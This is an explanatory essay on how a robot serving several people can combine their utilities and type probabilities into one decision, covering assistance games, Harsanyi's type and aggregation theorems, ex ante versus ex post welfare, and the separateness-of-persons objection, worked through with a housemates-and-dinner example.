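# How a robot can combine the utilities and type probabilities of several humans into one decision

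## What a robot serving several humans has to combine

A robot that works for several people has to base a single choice on their different preferences, their different beliefs and its own uncertainty about what each of them wants. For example, two housemates, Ana and Ben, share a robot that has time on Saturday afternoon to clean the flat or cook dinner, but not both. Ben would rather have dinner. Ana's preference depends on whether guests come that evening, and she and Ben disagree about how likely that is. The robot has only a rough idea of how much Ana cares about a tidy flat.

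The tools for this problem come from social choice theory and artificial intelligence research. Social choice theory, which began with Condorcet and Borda in eighteenth-century France, studies procedures for turning many votes, preferences or judgments into one collective decision (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Social Choice Theory*). In artificial intelligence research, a machine must also learn people's preferences before it can combine them. Conitzer (2019), in *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that economists can usually take an agent's preferences as given, whereas the designers of an AI system must choose its goals and, to some extent, how it forms its beliefs. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that a language-model assistant with several users needs an explicit rule for conflicts between them. Training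 on one user's instructions at a time supplies no such rule, so the model may favour whoever words a request most assertively.

### Expected utility

Decision theorists describe a choice under uncertainty by the available acts, the possible states of the world, and the outcome that each act has in each state. In 1954 Leonard Savage proved that if a person's preferences among acts obey certain postulates, a probability p(s) for each state and a utility for each outcome can represent them. The person then prefers whichever act has the higher expected utility. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, give the formula, which in simplified notation is

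EU(a) = Σₛ p(s) · u(a, s).

It is an average of the utilities that act a would bring in the various states, weighted by how probable the states are.

Suppose Ana gives a clean flat a utility of 10 if guests come and 2 if they do not, and gives dinner a utility of 4 either way. If she thinks guests are 60 per cent likely to come, a clean flat has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8, so she prefers it to dinner. If she thought they were only 20 per cent likely to come, its expected utility would fall to 3.6 and she would prefer dinner, even though her tastes had not changed.

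If we double all of Ana's numbers and add five, cleaning scores 18.6 and cooking 13, so she still chooses cleaning. Her choices in any other gamble would also stay the same. Her preferences therefore determine her utility function except for its zero and unit, which are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Ratios between differences in utility are still meaningful. The step from 2 to 4 is a quarter of the step from 2 to 10, which means Ana would be indifferent between cooking and cleaning if guests were 25 per cent likely.

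Rescaling a person's utilities does no harm when the robot serves only that person, but it can change the decision when the robot adds up two people's utilities. Suppose Ben values dinner at 7 and a clean flat at 5, and the totals for both people are 11.8 for cleaning and 11 for cooking. The robot cleans. Doubling Ben's numbers leaves his preferences unchanged, but the totals become 16.8 for cleaning and 18 for cooking, so the robot cooks instead. A later section discusses how to choose a common unit.

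### Types

The robot does not know Ana's utilities, and the standard way to model that kind of ignorance comes from the economist John Harsanyi. When players do not know one another's payoffs, what one player does depends on what she expects the other's payoffs to be, on what she expects the other to expect about hers, and so on, which had seemed to lead to an infinite regress. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, avoided the regress by putting everything private about a player, including both payoffs and beliefs, into one list of attributes. Each possible list is a "type". In the model, chance draws every player's type at the start from a joint probability distribution that all the players know, and each player then sees only their own. One of his examples has two competing firms, each ignorant of the other's costs and of how much the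 other knows about its own. Their uncertainty about which game they are in becomes uncertainty about the result of a random draw, which ordinary probability theory can handle.

The same device works for a robot and its humans, whom many papers call "principals". A human's type is everything relevant to the robot's choice that the robot does not know about that human, above all the human's utility function. A type probability is the probability that a given human has a given type. In the example, Ana has two possible types, since she may care most about tidiness, with the utilities already given, or most about food. The robot knows Ben's utilities.

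| | Clean, guests come | Clean, no guests | Cook, guests or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, tidy type | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Ana, food type | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Ben | 5 | 5 | 7 |

### The assistance game with one human

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot in this position as a player in what most later authors call an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that represents the human's type. The human knows θ. The robot starts with a prior probability for each possible θ and learns more from what the human does. A full specification lists the world states, the actions open to each player, the rule by which actions change the state, the possible values of θ, the reward function, the prior, and a discount on later rewards. The paper proves that some optimal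 pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the robot's current probabilities over θ, so the robot does not need to store the history that produced those probabilities.

The robot updates those probabilities with Bayes' rule. It multiplies the prior probability of each type by the probability that a human of that type would have done what this human just did, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the robot starts with 0.7 for Ana's food type and 0.3 for her tidy type. On Thursday Ana has half an hour to spare and spends it tidying the living room instead of cooking. According to the robot's model, the food type would do that with probability 0.2 and the tidy type with probability 0.9.

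- Food type: 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and 0.14 / 0.41 ≈ 0.34.
- Tidy type: 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 0.66.

If Ana lived alone, this one observation would change what the robot does on Saturday. With guests at 60 per cent, cooking had an expected utility of 6.8 before the update and cleaning 4.84. Afterwards cooking has 5.37 and cleaning 5.84. (The averages assume that a point of utility means the same for both of Ana's possible types, something her choices alone cannot establish.)

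The robot could also ask Ana. If her answer settled her type, the robot would cook for the food type and clean for the tidy type, and its expected result would rise from 5.84 to 7.21. A question is worth asking if it burdens Ana by less than the difference, about 1.37. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to assistants built on language models. These assistants estimate the user's intent and the value of a question before deciding whether to ask or act. On a benchmark of household tasks with simulated users, the method satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions.

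Because the human and the robot share a reward, the human also has a reason to teach the robot. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human makes two items, any mix of paperclips and staples, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The human values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot initially treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that assumed the human was working this way would conclude that θ is somewhere above a half and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to this human. Making one of each is worth 0.04 less than making two paperclips, but if the robot takes it as a sign that the human values the two kinds almost equally, it makes 50 of each, worth 50.

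How much a robot can learn therefore depends on how it assumes people choose. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives a case in which the human wants one of two block shapes and the wrong assumption prevents them from getting it. Placing a block at the side is the only good move for the shape the human wants, but one of two equally good moves for the other shape. A robot that models the human as a perfectly efficient solo worker gives the side move a likelihood of 1 under the true goal and 1/2 under the false one, so a prior of b for the true goal becomes 2b/(1 + b). A prior of 0.3 rises only to 0.46, and the robot goes on to build the wrong shape whatever the human does. A robot that expects the human to choose moves partly for what they convey raises the probability of the true goal above this limit.

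Computation was long the main obstacle. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, where earlier work had fewer than twenty. Their system uses a neural network to predict the goal and the human's next actions, then plans using those predictions. Paired with a simulated player, it built about a quarter of each house and cut the player's actions from roughly 245 to 179. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that imitates an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) gave the first efficient learning methods with a performance guarantee for repeated assistance games. Over many rounds, the human and assistant together earn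 at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also proved that no efficient method can guarantee a larger fraction unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

All of this work assumes that the human has a utility function. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that assistance games allow for uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether the person has one at all. The objection is a strong one when people find options incomparable. Benavoli and colleagues show that a human who must choose between two such options, and chooses differently on different days, will look irrational to the robot. They propose letting the robot represent incomplete preferences. The theorems about combining several humans' preferences mostly assume that each human has complete preferences and a utility function,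 so the objection applies to them too.

### The problem with several humans

With n humans the robot chooses among actions a, in a world whose state s it may not know. Each human i has a type tᵢ, and the list t = (t₁, …, tₙ) is a type profile. Human i's utility is uᵢ(a, s, tᵢ). The last ingredient is a welfare function W, which turns a list of n utilities into one number. The robot picks the action that maximises the expected value of W:

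Σₛ Σₜ p(s, t) · W(u₁(a, s, t₁), …, uₙ(a, s, tₙ)).

Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, study robots with an objective of this kind when the humans may also gain by misleading the robot. They mention two candidates for W, the sum of the utilities and the smallest utility. They also show how a robot that is still uncertain about the humans' rewards can optimise the average of W over the possibilities.

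After Thursday's observation, the expected total utility is 10.84 for cleaning and 12.37 for cooking, so Ana and Ben's robot cooks. Ben's preference for dinner outweighs what the robot has learned about Ana, and would do so until the probability that she is the tidy type passed about 0.88. Suppose Ana tidies again on Friday, and that her two choices are independent given her type. The probability rises to 0.90, the totals become 11.51 for cleaning and 11.41 for cooking, and the robot cleans. A robot that prioritizes the worse-off housemate would still cook. It takes the smaller of the two utilities for each state and type, then averages them, and gets 3.82 for cleaning and 4.31 for cooking. Both robots use the same evidence, so their decisions differ only because they use a different W.

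### Three sets of probabilities

The formula takes a single distribution p(s, t) as given. In practice, several sets of probabilities could be used for p(s, t), and they are easy to confuse.

Each human has beliefs about the world. Ana thinks guests are 60 per cent likely, and Ben thinks they are 20 per cent likely. This difference affects even Ana's share of the total. If she is the tidy type, cleaning is worth 6.8 to her by her own probabilities but 3.6 by Ben's, which is less than dinner is worth to her. A robot that used Ben's forecast would therefore cook on Ana's behalf, although by her own forecast she wants the flat cleaned.

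The robot also has its own type probabilities, such as the 0.34 and 0.66 that it assigned to Ana's possible types on Thursday. These probabilities don't apply to guests.

Finally, people may give the robot different type probabilities. Ben may be 90 per cent sure that Ana is the tidy type, while the robot's engineers put the probability at 30 per cent for people like her. Two engineers may also disagree. Someone then has to decide which probabilities the robot starts from.

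Disagreement about type probabilities is formally a case of differing beliefs about the world. Let the enlarged state s* = (s, t₁, …, tₙ) describe everything uncertain, including the types, and define each human's utility on enlarged states by vᵢ(a, s*) = uᵢ(a, s, tᵢ). Ben and the engineers then hold different probabilities over s*, just as Ana and Ben hold different probabilities about guests. Any theorem about people who disagree about the probabilities of states therefore also covers people who disagree about the probabilities of types, provided that its other assumptions hold for the enlarged states.

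One of those assumptions, which Savage's representation relies on, as Benavoli and colleagues note, is that utilities do not vary with the state. In the enlarged problem, the value of a clean flat to Ana does vary with the state, because her type is part of it. Without this assumption, the robot can infer only the product of probability and utility from people's choices. For example, a probability of 0.3 with utilities of 10 and 2 contributes as much to the sum as a probability of 0.6 with utilities of 5 and 1. The robot therefore cannot work out Ben's type probabilities from his choices alone, and has to get them from what he tells it or from some other source. Engineers with no stake in the dinner may also supply probabilities, which adds their beliefs to the problem but not their utilities.

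People's probabilities can differ simply because they have different evidence. Ben may be surer about Ana than the engineers are because he has lived with her for two years. Harsanyi called players' probabilities "consistent" if they could all come from each player updating the same basic distribution on private information. If Ben and the engineers are consistent in this sense, the robot does better to find out what Ben has seen than to average 0.9 and 0.3. Inconsistent probabilities are harder to combine because they have no common starting point, and sharing evidence may not bring them together.

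### Unanimity and dictatorship

Two conditions are often placed on the robot's rule. One is the Pareto condition, which requires the robot to prefer one option to another if every human does. Suppose the robot could also spend Saturday afternoon on its charger, which is worth 1 to Ana and 1 to Ben. Both would rather have it clean or cook, so it must not stay on the charger. The condition doesn't settle whether it should clean or cook if Ana wants one and Ben the other. In its "ex ante" form, the condition applies to preferences over gambles, with each human using their own beliefs. Ana's preference for a clean flat depends on her estimate of 60 per cent, and the robot has to count that preference whether or not the estimate is sensible.

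A dictatorship is a rule under which one human's preferences or beliefs settle the result whatever the others' are. Ben may lose on Saturday without anyone being a dictator, because the word describes the rule and not a single result. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition, the dictator is fixed in advance, and the group's decision equals that person's vote for every possible combination of votes. A robot that always did what Ana preferred would be following a dictatorship, but it would still satisfy the Pareto condition, since whatever both housemates prefer, Ana prefers. That is why the encyclopedia's *Arrow's Theorem* lists non-dictatorship as a separate requirement. Beliefs allow a less obvious kind of dictatorship, in which a robot might add up both housemates' utilities fairly but take every probability from Ana.

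These definitions let us ask precisely what is possible. If Ana and Ben share the same beliefs, which welfare functions respect their unanimous preferences, and what could justify each person's weight? How well can the robot do if it sees only how they rank the options, not how strongly they feel? If their beliefs differ, can any single set of probabilities and single welfare function satisfy the ex ante Pareto condition without making one of them a dictator? If not, which requirement should we relax, and should a person's weight then depend on how accurate their predictions turn out to be? And how do these answers change once Ana and Ben work out how the robot uses what they tell it?

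## Uncertainty about one human and disagreement among many

Before Thursday, the robot thought it 70 per cent likely that Ana was the food type. A second robot, in a house of ten people, knows that seven residents are food types and three are tidy types, with the same utilities as Ana's two possible types. Guests are again 60 per cent likely, so a food type's expected utility is 8 from dinner and 4 from a clean flat, and a tidy type's is 4 from dinner and 6.8 from a clean flat. Ana's robot scored cooking at 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.8 and cleaning at 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 6.8 = 4.84.

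The second robot gets the same two numbers when it averages utility over the ten residents. Both robots use the formula Σₜ p(t) · uₜ(a), where uₜ(a) is the utility of action a to someone of type t. The weight p(t) is the probability that Ana is of type t in the first robot's case, and the share of residents who are of type t in the second's.

Both calculations also assume a common unit for the two types' utilities. If we multiply all of the tidy type's utilities by four, cooking scores 10.4 and cleaning 10.96, and both robots clean. So the problem of comparing utilities between people arises even with one person whose type is unknown.

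The two calculations stop matching if the robot combines the residents' utilities in some way other than adding or averaging them. A robot that scores each action by the utility of the worst-off resident gives cooking a 4 in the larger house, because that is the tidy residents' utility. In Ana's flat it still gives cooking 6.8, her expected utility, because she is the only resident.

### What the robot gains by asking

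If Ana's robot asks her which type she is, its expected result rises from 6.8 to 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 6.8 = 7.64. Her answer also removes the problem of units, because the robot then only has to compare numbers on one scale.

The second robot already knows how many residents there are of each type. If it learns which residents are which type, it will still cook, the average will still be 6.8, and three people will still get 4 when they could have had 6.8. The problem of units will also remain. The robot can't do better because all ten residents share one flat and one afternoon. If they lived in ten separate flats, each with its own robot, learning each resident's type would raise their average to 7.64, just as it does for Ana.

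The two cases also differ when the same choice comes up every week. If Ana's robot can never find out her type, it should cook every Saturday, because cooking has the higher expected utility each time. Cleaning on three Saturdays in ten, to match the probabilities, would lower her expected utility from 6.8 to about 6.2 a week. In the larger house, the same schedule lowers the residents' average utility by the same amount, but it raises the tidy residents' average from 4 to 4.84. Many people would consider this a fair way of taking turns.

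Fickinger and colleagues proved a related result about a robot that learns from human choices. In each round, the robot picks one of several options or lets a human pick. It sees the choice but not how much anyone enjoyed it. The robot lets the humans choose for a while and then settles on one option. Its loss is measured against always taking the best option for the group. The loss is zero with a single human who always picks their favourite, but with several such humans, the total loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds for some utilities.

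A robot can serve one person by knowing only their favourite option, but to find a compromise between several people it must also know how they value the other options. Suppose Ana values curry at 0.55, soup at 0.45 and pizza at 0, while Ben values pizza at 0.55, soup at 0.45 and curry at 0. When choosing for themselves, Ana always picks curry and Ben always picks pizza, so the robot never sees anyone pick soup. Yet soup has the highest total utility, at 0.90 against 0.55 for each of the others.

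### Expectation before or after the welfare function

A robot that is uncertain about the types of several humans can apply the welfare function W either before or after it averages over the possible cases. If it applies W in each case and then averages, as before, it gets E[W(u₁, …, uₙ)]. Economists call this the "ex post" approach, because W is applied to how people fare after the uncertainty is resolved. In the "ex ante" approach, the robot first calculates each human's expected utility and then applies W, which gives W(E[u₁], …, E[uₙ]).

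Suppose the robot is considering making chilli. Ana gets a utility of 1 from it if she likes chilli and 0 if she doesn't, and the same is true of Ben. The robot gives each of them a 50 per cent chance of liking it.

| Ana's and Ben's tastes | Chance that both like it | Expected sum | Expected minimum | Minimum of expected utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always match | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Independent | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
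| Always opposed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The expected sum is 1 in every row because the expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations, whether or not the two quantities are independent. A robot that adds utilities therefore needs only each human's own type probabilities to choose, and it can take expectations before or after adding.

The expected minimum is the probability that both Ana and Ben like chilli, which their separate probabilities do not determine. If Ana likes chilli with probability p and Ben with probability q, the probability that both do can be anything from p + q − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to the smaller of p and q. To calculate it, the robot needs the joint distribution, meaning the probability of every combination of types. It also needs the joint distribution for most other rules that depend on how one person's utility compares with another's.

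Some rules fall in between. A robot might add the square roots of each person's utility, which favours gains to people who have less. It needs only each human's own type probabilities, because it still adds one term per person. *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2018) uses two plans to show that it matters whether the robot takes square roots before or after averaging over its uncertainty. Under the first plan, one person gets a utility of 9 and the other gets 81, and each is equally likely to get the larger amount. The second plan works the same way, with utilities of 25 and 64. Each person's expected utility is 45 under the first plan and 44.5 under the second, so both prefer the first. Whoever gets the larger amount, the square roots add up to 3 + 9 = 12 under the first plan and 5 + 8 = 13 under the second. A robot that takes square roots before averaging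 therefore picks the second plan, which violates the ex ante Pareto condition because both people prefer the first.

The order in which a robot takes the minimum and the expectation can also reverse its choice. In an example that Mongin and Pivato take from the legal scholars Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico, one option gives two people utilities of 3 and 1 for certain. The other gives 4 to one of them, chosen by a fair coin, and 0 to the other. A robot that maximises the minimum expected utility chooses the second option, where that minimum is 2 rather than 1. If it instead maximises the expected minimum, it chooses the first, where that value is 1 rather than 0. Adler and Sanchirico favour this second method, the ex post approach, under which more resources typically go to preventing disasters that harm a few people very badly. Mongin and Pivato (2019) later proposed two compromises between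 the approaches in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains Harsanyi's argument for adding utilities, the subject of the next section, using a step that also underlies these conflicts. Two people could face a gamble in which they both win or both lose, or a gamble in which exactly one of them wins. Each person's chance of winning is a half in both gambles, so neither has any reason to prefer one to the other. If the robot must be indifferent whenever all its humans are, it has to ignore whether their outcomes are linked. A robot using the expected minimum does not ignore this.

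That argument is weaker when the uncertainty is about types. Ana knows whether she likes chilli even if the robot doesn't, so the probability of 0.5 describes the robot's information and not a gamble that Ana faces. A robot that maximises the expected minimum over types may still choose something that both housemates dislike, but only because it doesn't know their tastes, and a robot that adds utilities can make the same mistake. Neither mistake overrides a preference between gambles that Ana and Ben share. When the uncertainty is about the weather or the guests, the humans are uncertain too, so the Pareto objection applies fully.

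### Deciding early or late

*Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems* (Myerson, 1981) connects the order of operations to when the decision is made. For example, suppose Ana and Ben's robot has six free hours on Saturday and there is a 50 per cent chance of rain. If it rains, an hour of the robot's time is worth 1 to Ana and 1/3 to Ben. If it stays dry, an hour is worth 1/3 to Ana and 1 to Ben.

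Suppose the robot wants to make its humans' utilities equal and as high as possible. If it waits until Saturday to see the weather, on a wet day it spends an hour and a half on Ana and four and a half hours on Ben, which gives each a utility of 1.5. On a dry day it does the reverse, with the same result. If it decides on Friday, it can promise all six hours to Ana if it rains and all six to Ben if it doesn't. Each then has an expected utility of 3, twice as much, although one of them will end up with nothing. A robot that maximises the sum of utilities gives all six hours to whoever values them more, whether it decides on Friday or on Saturday.

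Myerson's two theorems concern rules that pick one point from a set of achievable utilities. The first uses a linearity condition, which requires that people expect the same utility whether the decision is made early or late. Any rule that meets this condition, and never picks a point when another available point is better for everyone, must be utilitarian, meaning that it maximises a sum of utilities, possibly with unequal weights. Bachi and Rachmilevitch (2022) completed this theorem for two people by showing that the rules that qualify are exactly the utilitarian rules that settle ties in an egalitarian way.

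The second theorem uses a weaker concavity condition, which requires that deciding early not lower anyone's expected utility. If removing options the rule would not have picked must also leave its choice unchanged, the rule has to be either utilitarian or egalitarian. In the example, the robot that equalises utilities meets the weaker condition because both housemates gain from the early decision.

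The same reasoning applies if the uncertainty is about the housemates' types instead of the weather. The robot may not know which of them needs its time more, but may be able to find out on Saturday morning. If it maximises a sum, it can plan for each possible answer in advance and will have no reason to change the plan when it learns the answer. If it tries to equalise utilities, it may want on Saturday to abandon a plan that looked fair on Friday. Its designers then have to decide whether it should be able to bind itself to the earlier plan.

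Fickinger and colleagues take the ex post approach. Their robot averages W over the rewards that the humans may have, and they prove that a plan that is best for this averaged reward also has the highest expected value over all the cases. This holds because a plan's value is a sum of rewards, each weighted by how often the plan leads to the situation that earns it. Averaging the rewards before planning therefore gives the same total as averaging the plan's value afterwards.

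Two assumptions limit the theorem. The first is that the robot learns nothing more about the humans once it starts to act. If it can still ask Ana a question, it must keep the possibilities separate, because it can't work out the value of her answer from an averaged reward. The second is that the robot applies W to the reward in each situation, and not to what each human receives over the whole plan. This distinction matters when W is a minimum, but not when it is a sum. If the robot helps only Ana on Mondays and only Ben on Tuesdays, one of them gets nothing on each of those days, so the daily minimum is always zero, even if their yearly totals are high and equal.

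### When evidence about Ana is evidence about Ben

A robot can also use population shares to estimate the type of someone it has not met. If seven in ten people in a town are food types, and the robot knows nothing else about a new customer there, it should assign a probability of 0.7 to that customer being a food type.

Usually the robot does not know the shares exactly, and then it can learn about one person by watching another. Suppose Ana and Ben have just moved into a building where the robot thinks that either 80 per cent or 20 per cent of people are tidy types, and it considers the two equally likely. Each housemate is tidy with probability 0.5. If the robot finds out that Ana is a tidy type, the probability that the building is mostly tidy rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The probability that Ben is tidy becomes

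0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

Weaker evidence about Ana changes Ben's probability less. A tidy type would tidy the living room with probability 0.9, and a food type with probability 0.2. If the robot only sees Ana tidy the living room, it becomes 82 per cent sure that she is a tidy type and 61 per cent sure that Ben is.

This link between the housemates comes entirely from the robot's uncertainty about the building. If the robot already knew that exactly half of a very large population was tidy, learning Ana's type would not change its probabilities for Ben's. In a small group of known composition, learning that one person has a type can make it less likely that another does. The robot in the house of ten knows there are seven food types. If it learns that one resident is a food type, six remain among the other nine, and the probability for each of them falls from 0.7 to 0.67.

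A robot that adds utilities can choose between cooking and cleaning using separate probabilities for Ana's and Ben's types. To update those probabilities as it learns, however, it needs the joint distribution, which describes how their types are related. This relation also affects how useful a question is, since Ana's answer may improve the robot's estimate of Ben's type. Systems that learn preferences from many people's pooled choices rely on such relations, and a later section covers what pooling can hide.

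### The impartial observer

In 1953, Harsanyi offered a moral reason to treat ten people's disagreement as one person's uncertainty. Such a reason would mean that the formula the two robots share is more than a coincidence. He proposed that a judgment about society is impartial if a person would make it while having "exactly the same chance" of occupying each position in that society. The economist William Vickrey had sketched a similar idea in 1945.

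Vickrey's observer does not know what income they will have but keeps their own tastes. Mongin (2001) points out in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics* that this gives a utilitarian formula only if everyone has the same preferences. In 1955, Harsanyi had the observer also take on the tastes of whoever they become. In the house of ten, Harsanyi's observer has a 0.7 chance of becoming someone who gets 8 from dinner and a 0.3 chance of becoming someone who gets 4. The observer's expected utility is 6.8, by the same calculation Ana's robot made.

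Harsanyi's argument needs three assumptions:

- The observer maximises expected utility, including in gambles about whom they will become.
- One option is better for society than another if the observer, with an equal chance of being anyone, would prefer it.
- When the observer imagines being Ana for certain, they prefer whatever Ana prefers.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show why the result is a weighted sum. By the third assumption, the observer imagining life as Ana ranks all gambles exactly as Ana does, so the observer's utility for being Ana is a constant plus a positive multiple of Ana's own utility. The same holds for Ben. With a half chance of being each, the observer's expected utility is half the utility for being Ana plus half the utility for being Ben. The constants are the same for every option, so the choice depends only on a weighted sum of Ana's and Ben's own utilities.

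The weights need not be equal even though the chances are. Suppose Ana's and Ben's utilities each run from 0 to 1. On the observer's scale, being Ana ranges from 0.5 at her worst to 0.9 at her best, and being Ben ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. If Ana's utility is a and Ben's is b, the observer's expected utility is

½(0.5 + 0.4a) + ½(0.2 + 0.6b) = 0.35 + 0.2a + 0.3b.

Ben's utility counts one and a half times as much as Ana's. The weights depend on how the observer compares the two lives, which the three assumptions do not determine.

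Critics have questioned each assumption. Mongin divides the second into two steps, from impartiality to ignorance and from ignorance to equal chances, and finds neither logically compelling. An observer who knew nothing about their future position might assign unequal probabilities. Different observers would then arrive at different weights, and Mongin and Pivato see no reason to prefer any of them. One could instead insist on equal chances because people deserve equal treatment, but Mongin and Pivato think this defeats the purpose of the argument, which was to make as few ethical assumptions as possible.

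John Rawls, the philosopher who popularized choosing from behind a "veil of ignorance", rejected using probabilities in that choice. In his version, people choose the arrangement whose worst position is best. Imagining oneself in an unknown position can therefore support maximizing either the sum of utilities or the lowest utility, depending on how one thinks people should choose in ignorance.

The observer's identity is also unclear, because someone who has given up all of their own preferences may no longer be anyone in particular. Mongin and Pivato doubt that a person can fully imagine having another's tastes.

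In 2010, Simon Grant and colleagues raised a more precise doubt, which Mongin and Pivato describe. They distinguish gambles over what will happen from gambles over whom one will be, and argue that an observer may reasonably treat the two differently. Their formula is the sum of fᵢ(Uᵢ), where Uᵢ is person i's expected utility and fᵢ is an increasing function. If the observer prefers uncertainty about what will happen to uncertainty about whom they will be, each function flattens as utility rises, as a square root does.

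Suppose half the residents of a house value soup at 9 and the other half value it at 1. Stew is equally likely to turn out well, in which case everyone values it at 9, or badly, in which case everyone values it at 1. Both dishes average 5, so Harsanyi's observer is indifferent. An observer who averages the square roots of each person's expected utility gives soup (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and stew √5, or about 2.24, and chooses stew. This observer treats a share of the population differently from a probability of the same size.

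### The separateness of persons

The best-known objection to the shared formula is that it treats several people as if they were one. As *The Separateness of Persons Objection* explains, accepting some pain at the dentist is sensible because it spares you worse pain later. Utilitarians apply the same reasoning across different people and accept a loss to one person for a larger gain to another. Rawls complained that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

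The two robots illustrate the complaint. If Ana's robot cooks and she turns out to be the tidy type, it took a risk that was good for her given the evidence it had. The three tidy residents in the larger house, however, could not have gained from dinner. They lose so that seven other people can gain, and nobody compensates them.

Giving extra weight to people who are badly off does not necessarily answer the objection. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. If the robot applies the square root to final utilities, soup and stew both score 2, because each puts half the weight on √9 and half on √1. The calculation again makes no distinction between one person's possible futures and different people's lives. *Prioritarianism and the separateness of persons* argues on such grounds that prioritarians fail in much the same way as utilitarians, because they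 are insensitive both to justifications that appeal to a person's own prospects and to the competing claims of different people.

*Prioritarianism*, a defence of the view, accepts that the one-person and many-person cases call for different treatment and uses autonomy to explain why. A person's own attitude to risk should count for something when a choice affects only that person, but no single person's attitude can settle a choice that affects several people. On this account, Ana's robot should find out how cautious she is before it gambles on her behalf, and it could still use prioritarianism to weigh her interests against Ben's.

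Others defend adding utilities across people directly. Hirose (2013), in *Aggregation and the Separateness of Persons*, distinguishes several possible meanings of the objection and rejects the claim that combining people's gains and losses ignores their separateness. R. M. Hare, quoted in *Sacrifice and Separate Persons* (2005), argued that equal concern for people is the same as giving equal weight to their interests. On Hare's view, a utilitarian treats other people's interests as a prudent person treats their own, without having to believe that they are all one person.

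Hare's reply answers the objection that the robot overlooked the three tidy residents, since each of them counts as much as anyone else. But the reply does not give them the justification that Ana's robot could give her, that cooking was the best bet for her by her own preferences. The robot needs a separate argument for why a larger total should decide between people who disagree. Harsanyi's observer provides one only if uncertainty about which person one will be should be treated like any other uncertainty.

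## Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum of utilities

Harsanyi's 1955 paper also gives an argument for adding utilities that needs no imaginary observer. It relies only on how the humans and the robot choose among gambles. Economists call the result the aggregation theorem, and it has four premises:

- Each human maximises expected utility.
- The robot maximises the expected value of a utility function V of its own.
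- The humans and the robot all use the same probabilities.
- If every human finds one gamble at least as good as another, so does the robot. If at least one of them also strictly prefers it, the robot strictly prefers it too.

It follows that there are positive weights w₁, …, wₙ and a constant c such that, for every outcome x,

V(x) = w₁u₁(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x) + c.

The constant never affects a choice, so the robot in effect maximises a weighted sum of the humans' utilities.

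The signs of the weights depend on the last premise. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note, Harsanyi's 1955 version required only indifference between two options when everyone is indifferent between them. A robot that minimized Ana and Ben's total utility would meet that requirement, so the weights could be negative. The Pareto condition from the first section applies when every human strictly prefers one option to another. If there is at least one such pair of options, the condition rules out negative weights but allows zero weights, such as Ben's when Ana is a dictator.

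### The proof for two people

In the earlier dinner example, curry is worth 0.55 to Ana and 0 to Ben, pizza is worth 0 to Ana and 0.55 to Ben, and soup is worth 0.45 to each. We can plot each dish as a point, with Ana's utility on the horizontal axis and Ben's on the vertical. A coin toss between curry and pizza gives each person an expected utility of 0.275, which is the midpoint of the line segment joining those two dishes. Other odds give other points on the segment, and gambles over all three dishes fill in the triangle between them. For any set of options, the pairs of expected utilities that gambles can achieve form a convex set, which contains the line segment between any two of its points.

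The proof then takes four steps.

1. Two gambles at the same point give Ana the same expected utility, and Ben too. Both housemates are indifferent between them, so the robot must be as well. Its utility therefore depends only on the point, and we can write it as W(a, b).
2. The robot maximises expected utility, so it values a coin toss between two gambles at the average of their values. The same holds for other odds. W therefore changes at a constant rate along any straight line in the set.
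3. A function that does this throughout a convex set has the form w_A·a + w_B·b + c. In the example, the robot's utilities for the three dishes determine w_A, w_B and c. Every other point is a mixture of the dishes, so the formula holds across the triangle.
4. Some pairs of points differ only in Ana's utility. Ana prefers the one further right and Ben is indifferent, so the robot must prefer it and w_A must be positive. The same reasoning applies to w_B.

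If the housemates' tastes match perfectly or are exactly opposed, the set is a line segment. The formula still holds, but more than one pair of weights fits it.

Points with the same weighted sum of utilities lie on a straight line, and raising the sum moves this line outwards without changing its slope. The robot's best option is the last point of the set that the line touches. There it is a supporting line, which means the whole set lies on one side of it. If the weights sum to one, the best point of the triangle is soup when Ana's weight is between about 0.18 and 0.82, curry when it is higher, and pizza when it is lower.

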